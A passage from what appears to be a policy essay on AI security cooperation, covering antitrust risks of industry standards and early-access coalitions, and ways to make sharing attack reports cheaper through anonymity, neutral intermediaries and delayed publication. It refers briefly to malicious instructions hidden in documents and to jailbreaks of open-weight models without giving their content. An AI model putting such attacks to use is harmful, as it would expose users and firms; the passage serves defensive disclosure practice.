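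Supporters of common standards reply that the danger is real, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make that hard to deny. They can also design rules that grow stricter with risk. Mitch and colleagues found that successful security regimes match their requirements to a firm's risk and its ability to comply. Under such a rule, a laboratory with a powerful secret model would spend the most on compliance and the insurance startup would spend very little. The Schiff-Banks bill, which protects information exchanges between companies, also forbids them to use that protection to fix prices, divide up markets, organize boycotts or share information about costs.

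This reply is convincing for standards that anyone can read and comment on, but less so for agreements about access and timing. Under the bill, two large developers could agree to limit a new model to selected partners if reducing risk was their only substantial purpose. They would have to notify the Justice Department, which would have to keep the notice from the public, so a startup that lost access might be unable to find out why. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that fell outside the exemption or would probably increase AI risks overall, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

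ProMarket raises a similar concern about Anthropic giving early access to members of Project Glasswing. It warns against a defensive coalition becoming a front for an illegal cartel and suggests that the companies ask the Justice Department for a review. Restricting a model that is very good at finding flaws has a plausible security purpose, but it also gives the selected companies a head start in securing their products.

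Large firms have the opportunity to exclude rivals and possibly a motive, but there is no documented case yet of a startup losing its market because of a security standard that large AI developers wrote. The best protection is probably to publish the reasons for each expensive requirement, let small firms propose cheaper ways to meet it, and keep decisions about release dates out of standards meetings.

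### Making it cheaper to share

In the numerical example, a firm will share if the weight it gives the next round is at least the cost of its own report divided by the value of the report it receives. A remedy can therefore lower that cost or raise that value. There is little direct evidence on how well the following remedies work for AI developers, so the case for each rests mainly on reasoning.

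Anonymous reports reduce the damage to a sender's reputation. If they cut that damage from 4 to 2, two equal firms need to value the next round at only 0.2 of the present one to keep sharing. But anonymity protects senders less in a small group. A member of the Frontier Model Forum that receives an anonymous report knows it came from one of five companies. The insurance startup could have the same problem if its report mentions claims letters and only four firms sell that service. It should describe the malicious instructions but not the kind of document that contained them.

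Anonymity also weakens reciprocity, because members who don't know who sent each report can't stop sharing with a firm that sends none. A neutral intermediary could solve this by recording who contributes while hiding the names from other members. It could also remove trade secrets from reports and check their accuracy before passing them on.

An intermediary might also help small firms together overcome the barrier that excludes each of them alone. Suppose 30 startups each send it a report worth 1 to a large company, and 18 of these are duplicates. The other 12 are worth 12 in total, so a large company would gain by sending its own report in return, even at a loss of 4. Each startup would still be tempted to let the other 29 do the writing. The intermediary could require an occasional report from every member, but it would do better to make reporting so easy that few people bother to avoid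 it. A software foundation or a model-hosting platform seems suitable, because small developers already use it and it doesn't sell insurance software. It would need money for staff to check reports, and it would have to protect the reports from attackers, who would want to read them.

Delayed publication can help people who don't belong to any sharing group. The insurance startup could warn its competitors privately, fix its own system, and publish an account 90 days later, when the news is less likely to frighten customers. The account can describe the attacker's method, but if the startup knows of a domain the attacker is using, it should immediately report the domain to someone who can block it.

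For open-weight models, waiting doesn't always make publication safe. A company can fix a jailbreak in a closed model and then describe it, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable. For those models, it would be better to publish a general warning with advice on filtering and give the working jailbreak only to developers who need it for testing. Someone must choose those developers, and if the choice depends on what each can offer in return, the insurance startup will be left out again.
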